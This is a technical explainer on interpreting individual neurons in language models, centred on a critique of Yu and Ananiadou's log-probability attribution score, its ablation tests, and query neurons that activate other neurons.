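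A lens has to be fitted only once per model, and sometimes it can be reused on another model. The *jacobian lens* folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for specific models. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model trained from it.

### Do directions really drift?

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If two layers used different coordinates, a vector that means "John" in one should mean something else, or nothing, in the other. The finding is evidence against a common belief, which results on the tuned lens helped create, that layers do not share coordinates. If they didn't, one could hardly compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 25.

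This does not necessarily contradict the drifting covariance. Covariance describes which directions the stream uses heavily, and this can change just because later layers write different things. The stream mostly encodes the current token early on and contains much more about the prediction later, so the statistics would look quite different at the two depths even if every direction kept its meaning. Belrose and colleagues' results also fit gradual change, since their learned matrices usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss.

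However, a fixed basis isn't automatically the unembedding's basis. If adding $v$ at layer $l$ has the same effect as adding it at layer $l'$, then for small vectors

$$J^{l} v \approx J^{l'} v .$$

At the last layer $J$ is the identity. So if the meaning stayed fixed through the last layer, $J^{l} v$ would be close to $v$ in every layer, and the logit lens would work as well as the J-lens. But the finding covers only *most* layers, so a conversion near the output is still possible. That would also fit the sharp change in covariance at the final layer, and the fact that J-lens readouts turn into next-token predictions only in the last few layers. Shone and Dunlap read neurons with the J-lens, and their result supports comparing neurons across layers more strongly than it supports reading them with the bare unembedding.

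Whatever matrix it uses, a linear lens also gives the same ranked list for a vector and for twice that vector, even though the model may respond to them differently. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that made a model perform four different tasks depending on how strongly it was added. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons are probably less extreme, but a neuron's list still may not be equally accurate for weak and strong activations.

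### Is one neuron a sensible thing to read?

For several years, many interpretability researchers would have doubted that individual neurons could be interpreted, because they had found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small experiment by Anthropic in which a network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. If real models do the same, a neuron is an arbitrary mixture of concepts, and recovering them requires a second trained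 network such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.

A study listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, probed seven language models for over 100 features. It found superposition in early layers but seemingly dedicated neurons for higher-level features in middle layers. More recently, Arora and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's computation based on neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders.

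Shone and Dunlap's approach was to ask what a neuron adds to the stream, in place of what activates it. By that standard the "John" neuron, L28 n2760, is not polysemantic, because it contributes the same name to unrelated texts. Their estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of cases must depend on what counts as unrelated. Yu and Ananiadou's neuron for "basketball", "rock" and "jazz" looks like one of the rare exceptions, at least through the logit lens. (Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though mostly ones with related meanings.)

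The boldest case for neurons comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its founding examples of superposition. In Cammarata's view, most apparent mixtures come from neurons coming to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

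Tigges and colleagues took firmer measurements in the companion study, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks ("experts"), and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats per token, for example, the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. AI agents also wrote descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, and its simulated activations reversed 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

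inneratom-ai point out that the 7.8% sparsity figure leaves out the shared expert, a feed-forward network that processes every token in addition to the selected experts. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. They also measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is still a lot to read for one token. An average loss can also hide damage to rare facts, which are often what attribution is used to study.

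Routing may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens. inneratom-ai have not run this check on Goodfire's model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual text, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Such tests matter because ordinary text is easier, and a main reason to look inside models is to anticipate surprising behaviour.

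Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons are sensible units to study, but their readouts will still be noisy. Llama-7B has 32,000 tokens and only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so the tokens' unembedding rows cannot all be perpendicular. A neuron that writes "John" will therefore have small nonzero scores for thousands of unrelated words, and a large activation multiplies those scores too.

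## Scoring neurons by their effect on log-probability

A readout ranks tokens for one neuron, so attributing a token to neurons requires a different score. Yu and Ananiadou score each neuron by how much the answer's log-probability increases when they add the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. They compute the probabilities before and after with the logit lens. Unlike a direct logit contribution, this score accounts for the neuron's effect on competing tokens.

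### The score step by step

Let $w$ be the answer token and $x$ the residual stream at the last position just before the neuron's layer writes to it. In a feed-forward layer, the attention part has already added its output, so $x = h^{l-1} + A^{l}$. The score of a neuron with activation $m$ and output vector $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(mv) = \log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of $w$ that the logit lens gives for $x$. To rank all the neurons for a prompt:

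1. Run the model once, and store the activations and the stream before each feed-forward layer.
2. Apply the lens to each stored stream and record the answer's log-probability.
3. For each neuron, add $mv$ to the stream at its layer, apply the lens again, and subtract the first log-probability from the second.
4. Sort the neurons by the difference.

Step 3 adds one neuron at a time, so it scores each neuron in Llama-7B as if the other 11,007 in its layer had written nothing. The later layers never run on the altered stream, which means that the score measures only a direct effect. A feed-forward neuron acting above the word "France" gets no score at all. (Yu and Ananiadou have a separate score for "query neurons", which matter because they activate the high-scoring ones.)

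The same formula works for attention, with $x = h^{l-1}$. Yu and Ananiadou split each head into "attention neurons", one for each column of the head's output matrix, and score those too.

With the scale fixed, the score is the logarithm of the ratio $p'_w/p_w$ given earlier, where $p_t$ is now the lens's probability for token $t$ before the neuron acts:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(mv) = c_w - \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{c_t}.$$

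The first term is the direct logit contribution. The second subtracts the neuron's effect on the whole vocabulary, with more weight on tokens that are already likely. For small contributions, the score is roughly $c_w - \sum_t p_t c_t$, the neuron's contribution to the answer minus its average contribution to all tokens, weighted by the lens's current probabilities $p_t$.

*Locating Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, applied the score to "The capital of France is" in Llama-7B. The top feed-forward neuron, number 5771 in layer 19, scored 0.25, which means it multiplies the lens's probability of "Paris" by about 1.29. "Paris" ranks 31,983rd out of 32,000 tokens in the readout of the neuron's output vector, but the neuron's activation is negative (−4.86), which reverses the ranking and puts "Paris" near the top along with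 "city", "cities" and "mayor".

### Why log-probability?

Take Yu and Ananiadou's four-token vocabulary again, with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the first token is the answer, and compare two neurons, ignoring the division by $s$:

| Contributions to the four logits | Rise in the answer's logit | Answer's probability | Log-probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3% → 20% | 1.81 |
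| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 3% → 20% | 1.81 |

The second neuron adds 3 more than the first to every logit, but the softmax cancels this difference, so the two have identical effects on the prediction. Direct logit attribution would still give the second neuron twice the score of the first. In the formula for the log-probability score, the second term is 1.19 for the first neuron and 4.19 for the second, so both score 1.81.

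The probability increase is also the same for both neurons, about 16 percentage points, so this example gives no reason to take the logarithm. The reason is that the lens usually gives the answer a tiny probability until fairly late in the model. If a neuron adds a small amount $\ell$ to the answer's logit and nothing to the others, the answer's probability $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\ell$, while its log-probability rises by about $(1-p)\ell$. The factor $p$ makes the probability increase negligible wherever the answer is still unlikely. For a neuron that adds 0.25:

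| Answer's probability before | Probability increase | Log-probability increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.003 points | 0.25 |
| 20% | 4.3 points | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.1 points | 0.01 |

Between the first two rows, the probability increase grows about 1,500-fold for the same contribution. The choice of score has a large effect on real rankings. In Llama-7B, the neurons with the largest probability increases were all in layers 23 to 31, whereas those with the highest log-probability scores came from layers 17 to 31. The earlier version found something similar for whole layers of a 16-layer model answering "Paris". Only the attention parts of layers 14 and 15 had large probability increases, but attention layers 11 to 15 and feed-forward layers 12 and 13 had large log-probability increases.

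Yu and Ananiadou also checked how much the score of a fixed vector depends on where one adds it. They divided the straight line from the initial embedding $h^{0}$ to the final vector $h^{L}$ into 60 equal steps and applied the lens at each point. Every step adds the same vector, so an ideal score would rise by the same amount at each step. On average in Llama-7B, the log-probability rose roughly linearly for the first 40 steps and then more slowly, while the probability rose roughly linearly only over the last 20.

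If the scale is fixed, the slope of log-probability can only fall along the line, because the logits change linearly and log-probability is a concave function of them. This causes the problem in the last row of the table, where a neuron that promotes an already nearly certain answer scores close to zero. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge the slower slope and suggest that capturing the importance of the deepest layers could lead to better methods. The problem probably did little harm in their experiments, where Llama-7B gave the correct answer an average probability of only 21.5%. But if a model gave the answer 99% probability several layers before the end, neurons that promoted it in those last layers would get almost no score. Using log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would avoid this, because adding $\ell$ to the answer's logit alone raises the log-odds by exactly $\ell$ at any probability.

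### "Paris" or just a city?

The score measures the answer against the tokens that are likely under the lens at that layer, so how general neurons score relative to specific ones depends on depth. Suppose that in a middle layer the lens assigns 1% probability to "Paris", 9% to other cities and 90% to everything else. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of every city scores 0.84, and a neuron that adds 1 to "Paris" alone scores 0.98. The scores are close, even though the first neuron raises the logits of Paris and London equally.

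Now suppose that in a later layer "Paris" has 30% of the probability, other cities 60% and everything else 10%. The general city neuron scores 0.07 and the specific one 0.58. The competitors are now mostly other cities, so promoting all cities barely raises the log-probability of "Paris".

In both cases, the score correctly measures what made "Paris" more likely at that point. But a list full of general neurons, such as the "city" neuron in layer 19, could mislead someone who wants to know why the model answered "Paris" and not "London". The difference between the two logits would be a better measure for that question, since it gives the general neuron a score of zero at any depth.

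Many of the high-scoring neurons may be general ones. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons whose scores ranked in the top 300 for more than half the sentences of a given type. Llama-7B had 13 such neurons for languages, 18 for capitals, 84 for numbers and 95 for months. On average, these shared neurons filled 14.1% of the top 300 places in Llama-7B and 27.6% in GPT2-large. A neuron that scores highly on most sentences about months is unlikely to be specific to one month, though it could still help by ruling out words that aren't months.

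### Which scale does the lens use?

The paper's equations apply the unembedding to the stream without the final normalisation. Both GPT2-large and Llama-7B do normalise, so one has to check the released code to see whether the scores include this step. Including it can change the scores because the softmax is sensitive to the overall size of the logits. In the example with four tokens, dividing all logits and contributions by 2 reduces the first neuron's score from 1.81 to 0.84, which is less than half.

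One option is to divide $x$ and $x + mv$ each by its own root mean square, as the ordinary logit lens does. A neuron's score then includes the effect of changing the scale, so a neuron whose output has no component along any row of the unembedding can still have a nonzero score. It also gives more weight to neurons in middle layers, where the residual stream usually has a smaller norm than at the end. If the scale is 1 at layer 17 and 3 at the end, a neuron in layer 17 counts for about three times its actual direct contribution to the final logits.

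The alternative is to divide everything by the final scale $s$ from the original run. This makes each $c_t$ equal to the direct logit contribution, so it fits the frozen-scale algebra. But it also divides the short vectors of the middle layers by a large number, which makes the lens's probabilities there closer to uniform. The score then contains less information about which competing tokens matter at that depth.

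There is a simple check on whether an implementation normalises at all. The score of a whole layer starts from the stream where the previous layer's score ended, so if one uses the same lens throughout, the scores of all attention and feed-forward layers add up exactly to

$$\log p(w \mid h^{L}) - \log p(w \mid h^{0}).$$

With either kind of normalisation, $p(w \mid h^{L})$ is the model's real output probability. Without any, it isn't.

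Yu and Ananiadou's published layer scores allow a rough version of this check. For language questions in Llama-7B, attention layers sum to 6.28 and feed-forward layers to 1.74. If these are natural logarithms, the answer's probability rises by a factor of about 3,000, which would bring it to around 10% if the lens starts out treating all 32,000 tokens as equally likely. Repeating this for all six types of question and averaging gives about 18% for Llama-7B and 6% for GPT2-large, compared with actual average probabilities of 21.5% and 7.1%. These estimates should be somewhat low because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean. The published scores therefore look consistent with a normalised calculation, but we can't tell from them which scale the code uses.

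### The seven rival scores

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven other static scores. In the table below, $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the output vector, and $\mathrm{rank}(w)$ is the answer's position in the neuron's readout, where 1 is the top.

| Score | Formula | Depends on the answer? | Depends on the activation? | Depends on the stream $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability increase | $\log p(w \mid x+mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
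| Probability increase | $p(w \mid x+mv) - p(w \mid x)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probability of the neuron alone | $\log p(w \mid mv)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation size over rank | $\lvert m \rvert / \mathrm{rank}(w)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reciprocal rank | $1/\mathrm{rank}(w)$ | Yes | No | No |
| Activation size times vector norm | $\lvert m \rvert\, \lVert v \rVert$ | No | Yes | No |
| Activation size | $\lvert m \rvert$ | No | Yes | No |
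| Vector norm | $\lVert v \rVert$ | No | No | No |

Some of these are very weak baselines. Ranking by vector norm selects the same ten neurons for every prompt. Rankings by activation size, or by its product with the norm, vary between prompts, but for any given prompt they would select the same neurons to explain "Paris" as "London".

The product comes from Geva and colleagues, who used it to find the largest contributors to a layer's output. In the earlier version's "Paris" example, the four neurons with the highest products were all in layer 31, where output vectors are much longer. Three of them had log-probability scores between −0.016 and 0.002, so they made almost no difference to "Paris". The fourth scored 0.145, not far behind the best neurons, even though "Paris" comes 16,175th in its readout, in the middle of the vocabulary. Its top tokens are fragments like "Kontrola" and "lär",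 which give no hint that it helps "Paris". If the scale is fixed, it can only help by lowering the tokens that were competing with "Paris", relative to "Paris" itself.

The most informative rival is the log-probability of the neuron alone. It applies the softmax to the neuron's own logit contributions, as if the rest of the stream didn't exist. With $B$ tokens in the vocabulary,

$$\log p(w \mid mv) = -\log B + \Big[c_w - \log \tfrac{1}{B}\sum_t e^{c_t}\Big].$$

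The bracket is the log-probability increase for a stream in which all tokens are equally likely. So the two scores differ only in whether they weight competing tokens by the lens's current probabilities or equally. Yu and Ananiadou reasonably call the equal-weight score similar to direct logit attribution, but direct logit attribution uses $c_w$ and ignores competing tokens. Unfortunately, the comparison didn't include plain $c_w$ or a difference between two logits, the scores researchers use most often.

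The two rank-based scores may mishandle gated neurons. Yu and Ananiadou define the rank by projecting $v$ without multiplying it by the activation. Taken literally, this definition would rank "Paris" 31,983rd for the top neuron in layer 19, but "Paris" ranks 17th once the neuron's negative activation is included. The reciprocal rank would be about 1,900 times too small. If the code follows the definition, these two scores were at an unfair disadvantage on Llama-7B.

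### The ablation test

For the test, Yu and Ananiadou took TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept a question only if the model ranked the correct token among its top ten predictions and above all other words of the same type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each score and sentence, they took the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons, set their parameters to zero, reran the model and measured how far the correct answer fell.

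They measured the fall in the answer's probability, log-probability and reciprocal rank (1 if it comes first, ½ if second, and so on). The whole model runs again, so the measurements include any resulting changes in later layers. This makes the test causal, even though the scores are static.

The log-probability score did best on every measure in both models. Removing the ten neurons it scored highest cut the answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large. These are large drops for ten neurons out of 352,256 and 184,320, respectively. The vector norm and its product with activation size were useless, and activation size alone helped little. Activation size divided by rank worked well, and better than reciprocal rank alone.

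However, the margin over the next-best score was small. In Llama-7B, removing the ten neurons with the highest log-probability alone left the answer at 10.8% (a drop of 10.7 points), compared with 9.2% (a drop of 12.3 points) for the winning score. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking whether a neuron writes the answer at all, and weighting the competitors correctly adds a bit more. The log-probability score also did better than probability increase, which suggests that at least some of the neurons it found in layers 17 to 22 matter.

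A larger intervention had a much larger effect. Yu and Ananiadou removed the top 200 attention neurons and top 100 feed-forward neurons for each sentence. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, and its reciprocal rank by 96.3% and 96.9%. As a control, they removed 300 random neurons, which lowered reciprocal rank by 0.22% and probability by 0.14%. (The text of the paper's appendix gives slightly smaller effects for the chosen neurons, with falls in probability of 98.7% and 97.1%, but the table beside it agrees with the main figures.)

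The random control rules out little except the possibility that removing *any* 300 neurons destroys the answer. A random neuron in a large model is usually close to inactive on a given prompt, so removing it changes almost nothing. The selected neurons probably have much larger activations, and removing 300 strongly active neurons might damage the model's predictions in general. A stricter control would remove neurons from the same layers with similar activations but low scores, or the top-scoring neurons for a different question.

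Yu and Ananiadou ran a control of the latter kind on attention heads. They removed the top 1% of heads for each type of knowledge (7 heads in GPT2-large and 10 in Llama-7B). The answer's probability fell by 53.3% and 48.2% on questions of that type, but only by 9.5% and 8.7% on questions of unrelated types. Types with similar meanings, such as capitals and countries, shared many heads. This is good evidence that the score finds heads involved in particular kinds of answer, not just heads that all answers depend on. They report no such comparison for the 300 neurons.

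The test also can't reveal neurons that all eight methods miss. Each method uses only a neuron's activation, its output vector and the residual stream at its own layer, so a neuron that acts mainly through later layers has little chance of reaching any method's top ten, including the winner's. Yu and Ananiadou note that they studied only six types of knowledge and two models, and that static methods still need to be compared with causal and gradient-based ones. They left those out because of the computation required to apply them to individual neurons. Others have since made such comparisons.

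### Positive and negative scores mostly cancel

Yu and Ananiadou wanted the score of a combination to be close to the sum of its parts' scores. The two are equal for whole layers, which the normalisation check relies on, but only approximately equal for neurons within a layer, because step 3 starts from the same $x$ for every neuron.

In the four-token example, the neuron with contributions (3, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.81. Two copies of it would have scores totalling 3.63, but adding both raises the log-probability by only 3.00. After the first copy, the answer is already at 20%, so there is less left for the second to gain. More generally, for two neurons with small contributions $c$ and $c'$,

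$$\mathrm{Imp}(\text{both}) \approx \mathrm{Imp}(c) + \mathrm{Imp}(c') - \mathrm{Cov}_p(c, c'),$$

where the covariance runs over tokens, weighted by the lens's probabilities. Neurons that promote the same likely tokens are worth less together than separately, and neurons that push in opposite directions are worth more.

The earlier version tested additivity by combining a layer's helpful neurons one at a time. The log-probability increase grew along a nearly straight line, and the probability increase did not. But this used only neurons with positive scores. The full picture looks quite different, as Yu and Ananiadou show in their totals for the feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B. The column of negative scores below is the difference between their totals for all neurons and for positive ones:

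| Type of answer | Layers scored as wholes | All neurons | Positive scores | Negative scores | Top 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.74 | 2.5 | 77.4 | −74.9 | 6.4 |
| Capital | 4.30 | 5.1 | 77.6 | −72.5 | 6.3 |
| Country | 2.90 | 3.6 | 69.8 | −66.2 | 5.5 |
| Colour | 4.02 | 4.9 | 90.6 | −85.7 | 6.1 |
| Number | 5.60 | 6.5 | 71.6 | −65.1 | 6.6 |
| Month | 3.05 | 2.8 | 69.1 | −66.3 | 7.0 |

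The first two columns of numbers would be equal if the score were perfectly additive. For languages they differ by 0.76, which is very small compared with the 152 units of positive and negative scores in the sum but large compared with the layers' actual total of 1.74. Adding scores therefore works well enough for a few neurons but poorly for estimating a small net effect from hundreds of thousands of them.

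The positive total of 77.4 is a sum of separate effects, each calculated as if the neuron were acting alone. The positive neurons acting together couldn't produce an increase that large. If the answer starts at a probability of 1 in 32,000, its log-probability can rise by at most 10.4 before the answer is certain.

Much of it probably comes from neurons that have nothing to do with the answer. Because the tokens' unembedding rows overlap, almost any active neuron will push "French" or "Paris" slightly up or down by chance. Across 352,256 neurons, these small effects add up to large positive and negative totals that mostly cancel.

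This affects how to read the claim that a few neurons account for the prediction. Yu and Ananiadou observe that the top 100 feed-forward neurons have a total score similar to that of all neurons. For numbers, the totals are nearly equal, at 6.6 for the top 100 and 6.5 for all neurons. For languages, the top 100 total 6.4, about two and a half times the 2.5 for all neurons. In GPT2-large, the top 100 total 4.2 for languages and all neurons total 0.0.

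The other neurons can still contribute even when the top neurons' scores match the total exactly. In the language example, the positive neurons outside the top 100 total 71.0 and the negative neurons total −74.9. If the overall total is positive, some number of top neurons will always match it, because the positive scores add up to much more than the overall total. That number depends largely on how the remaining scores cancel.

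The top-ranked neurons are still unusual. The top 100 are about 0.03% of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons but account for 8% of the total positive score for languages. They score 0.064 on average, compared with around 0.0004 for the other positive-scoring neurons, assuming about half of all neurons have positive scores. The ablation results also show that removing the top neurons has a strong effect.

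The scores predict the size of that effect less reliably. For languages in Llama-7B, the scores of the 200 attention neurons sum to 5.0 and those of the 100 feed-forward neurons to 6.4. Together, these totals imply that removing the neurons would cut the answer's probability by a factor of about 90,000, but the measured fall was 99%, a factor of about 100. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since a few sentences where the answer stays probable can dominate the average. The rest would have to come from overlap between the neurons and from changes in how later layers respond, which the sum leaves out.

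Removing neurons also tests only whether they are necessary. Testing whether the top 300 are enough to produce the answer would require keeping them and removing the rest, and Yu and Ananiadou report no such test. Its outcome is hard to predict because of the large cancelling totals. Removing all the neurons with small scores at once might change little, or it might remove some that the model depends on to suppress wrong answers.

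## Finding the neurons that activate other neurons

A neuron can contribute to an answer by activating other neurons, without promoting the answer itself. On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou trace a chain of three neurons for the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", in which the surname is split into two tokens, "Dun" and "can". Neuron 5005 in layer 5 activates at "can". The layer-15 attention neuron that is mostly about basketball takes in this neuron's output and writes to the last position. There it helps activate neuron 1674 in layer 22, the one for basketball, rock and jazz. The log-probability score leaves out the layer-5 neuron because that neuron acts at an earlier position.

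Neurons that raise the answer's probability directly are *value neurons*, and the ones that activate them are *query neurons*. (Neither term refers to the query and value vectors inside attention heads.) Some neurons are both, like the attention neuron in this example. Yu and Ananiadou use a second static score to look for query neurons. This score also takes one forward pass to compute.

### Inner products between neurons

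Take a value neuron $n$ in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2, with input vector $u_n$. The residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so its inner product with $u_n$, which determines the neuron's activation, is also a sum, with one term per component. For an earlier neuron $q$ with activation $m_q$ and output vector $v_q$, the term is

$$m_q\,(u_n \cdot v_q).$$

If $m_q = 4$ and $u_n \cdot v_q = 0.5$, neuron $q$ adds 2 to the value neuron's input. Only components that write to the last position add directly to this input. Attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network score highly by this measure. In Llama-7B, attention layers 16, 18, 19 and 21 both activate the feed-forward value neurons and directly promote languages, capitals or countries.

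An attention neuron $e$ reads from every position. If $\alpha_p$ is the head's attention to position $p$, and $h_p$ is the stream there, its activation is

$$m_e = \sum_p \alpha_p\,(u_e \cdot h_p),$$

where $u_e$ is a row of the head's value matrix. A feed-forward neuron $q$ therefore contributes $\alpha_p\, m_{q,p}\,(u_e \cdot v_q)$ from each position, which is how a neuron acting at "can" gets credit.

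Each prompt has many attention value neurons, so one also has to combine the scores across them. Yu and Ananiadou describe a weighted sum but don't write out the weights. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025), a follow-up on multi-step questions, multiplies each inner product by the attention neuron's own log-probability score and keeps the positions separate instead of adding them up.

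### Removing the query neurons

To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons for each sentence. The answer's probability fell by 95% in both GPT2-large and Llama-7B, and its reciprocal rank fell by 92% in GPT2-large and 87% in Llama-7B. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered both measures by about 1%. Across all types of answer, the smallest fall in probability was 88%, for months in GPT2-large.

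Random neurons are an even weaker control here than they were for value neurons, because damage to an early layer spreads to every later layer. In GPT2-large, the first feed-forward layer ranks highest for all six types of answer. Removing many of its most active neurons might just corrupt the model's representation of the prompt. A better test would be to check whether the value neurons switch off.

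Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this check in *ACE*. They gave GPT-J questions that take two steps, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from, and removed the top 100 query neurons from a layer. Removing them from layer 16 reduced the model's performance by 46.2%, and from layer 18 by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while only 12 dropped out in other layers, as we would expect if the query neurons activate the value neurons. However, the paper's formula doesn't make clear which neuron's input vector enters the inner product, and its list of value layers includes layers 28 to 30, although GPT-J's layers are numbered only from 0 to 27.

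Yu and Ananiadou conclude that query neurons lie mostly in shallow and middle layers. They found that the number of neurons in the top 1,000 by query score but not by value score began to drop about 60% of the way through each model. "Shallow" describes GPT2-large better than Llama-7B. For capitals, the five feed-forward layers that contribute most to activating attention value neurons are layers 0 to 3 and 20 in GPT2-large, but layers 19, 20, 22, 23 and 24 of 32 in Llama-7B.

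Sentences of the same type share fewer query neurons than value neurons. In Llama-7B, one query neuron ranks in the top 300 on more than half of the language questions, compared with 13 value neurons. Averaged over all six types, such shared neurons make up 5.2% of the top 300 query neurons in Llama-7B and 15.7% in GPT2-large, well below the shares for value neurons. This makes sense if query neurons respond to the subject of the question, since questions about capitals, for example, all need the name of a city but mention different countries.

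Query neurons are also hard to read as words. One exception is neuron 8744 in layer 7 of Llama-7B, whose top tokens include "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna", but also "Kansas" and "wings". According to the Yu and Ananiadou project page, most of the others become readable after an attention head has transformed them. This would mean multiplying the neuron's output vector by the head's value and output matrices before applying the unembedding. After this step, the top tokens of neuron 5005 in layer 5 include "basketball", "NBA" and "court". The method is reasonable because the neuron's output reaches the last position through a head. But Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, and trying enough of them on one neuron will probably produce a list that looks meaningful. It would be safer to choose the head in advance, based on its attention on the prompt.

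### Where the shortcut can fail

Both models normalise the stream before every layer, so the value neuron's input is $u_n \cdot (\gamma \odot x)/s$. The equations in Yu and Ananiadou leave out this normalisation. At a single position, only the gain $\gamma$ can change the ranking of query neurons. In the attention case, the scale $s$ can change it too, because it differs between positions. If two neurons at different positions have the same score, but $s$ is 1 at the first position and 4 at the second, the first neuron's real contribution is four times as large. The forward pass already computes the scales, so correcting for them is easy.

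Attention neurons often have negative activations. Suppose one has an activation of −2 and promotes the answer because it is negative. One query neuron contributes −3 to the activation and another contributes +1. The first is responsible for the effect, but the second has the higher inner product. As with gated neurons, the signs of an attention neuron's vectors are arbitrary, so the sign of a raw inner product is too. Weighting the inner product by the value neuron's importance, as in the follow-up, doesn't help, because the importance stays the same when the vectors' signs are flipped. The code may correct for this, and the ablation results suggest that the rankings are useful either way.

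Yu and Ananiadou argue that the nonlinear function $g$ usually doesn't affect which query neuron matters more. This is reasonable for GPT-2, where each neuron applies a mostly increasing function to a single inner product. But a gated neuron in Llama-7B has two inner products, and they don't specify which one to use. In their paper on *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that the four possible sign combinations of the two products sometimes have quite different roles.

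The ranking can easily come out backwards. Take a value neuron that promotes "Paris" when its activation is positive, and two earlier neurons, P and Q:

| Source | Contribution to gate product | Contribution to linear product |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −3 |
| Q | 1 | 3 |
| Everything else | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

The activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(4) \times 2 = 7.86$. The gate vector ranks P first, but P slightly reduces the activation, which would be $\mathrm{Swish}(2) \times 5 = 8.81$ without it. Without Q, the activation would be $\mathrm{Swish}(3) \times (-1) = -2.86$, and the value neuron would push "Paris" down. Ranking by the linear vector gives the right order here, but a neuron that contributes only through the gate scores zero.

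Attention neurons have no gate, so this doesn't affect the query scores that Yu and Ananiadou used to choose the 1,000 neurons. But those scores take the attention weights $\alpha_p$ as given, so they leave out any effect an early neuron might have by making the head attend to "can".

The inner product covers only the direct route from $v_q$ to $u_n$, not routes through neurons in intermediate layers. Direct routes plausibly matter, because Shone and Dunlap found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a later neuron can respond to an early output directly. But a neuron in layer 5 could also activate one in layer 10 that activates the attention neuron in layer 15, and the layer 5 neuron's inner product with the attention neuron might then be zero. The start of the basketball chain is also uncertain. Yu and Ananiadou think it very possible that early attention layers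 bring information about "Tim" and "Dun" to "can", but they haven't verified it.

### Connections measured with gradients

A more general approach is to ask how much a neuron's activation changes when an earlier one changes. Arora and colleagues calculate this for pairs of neurons with RelP, their gradient method, which holds the normalisation scales and attention weights fixed. They then convert the result into a share of the output:

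$$\mathrm{flow}_{q \to n} = \frac{m_q}{m_n}\,\frac{\partial m_n}{\partial m_q}\;R_n,$$

where $R_n$ is neuron $n$'s own attribution score. Dividing by $m_n$ solves the problem with signs.

It also deals sensibly with gates. If a gated neuron has gate product $a$ and linear product $b$, and $q$ contributes $a_q$ and $b_q$ directly, the factor in front of $R_n$ works out as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_q}{a} + \frac{b_q}{b}\right).$$

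In the example, this formula gives P −50%, Q 87.5% and everything else 62.5%, which add up to 100%. The order and signs are now correct, but the sizes are still rough. Removing Q lowers the activation by 136%, and removing P raises it by only 12%. For direct connections at one position, the formula needs just two inner products, so a static method could use it without computing gradients.

The idea of a graph with weighted connections comes from work on learned features. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "attribution graphs", in which a feature's activity equals the sum of its incoming connections, up to its activation threshold. Unlike a graph of neurons, an attribution graph requires replacing the model's feed-forward layers with these features, and the resulting model matches the original's outputs in only about half of cases.

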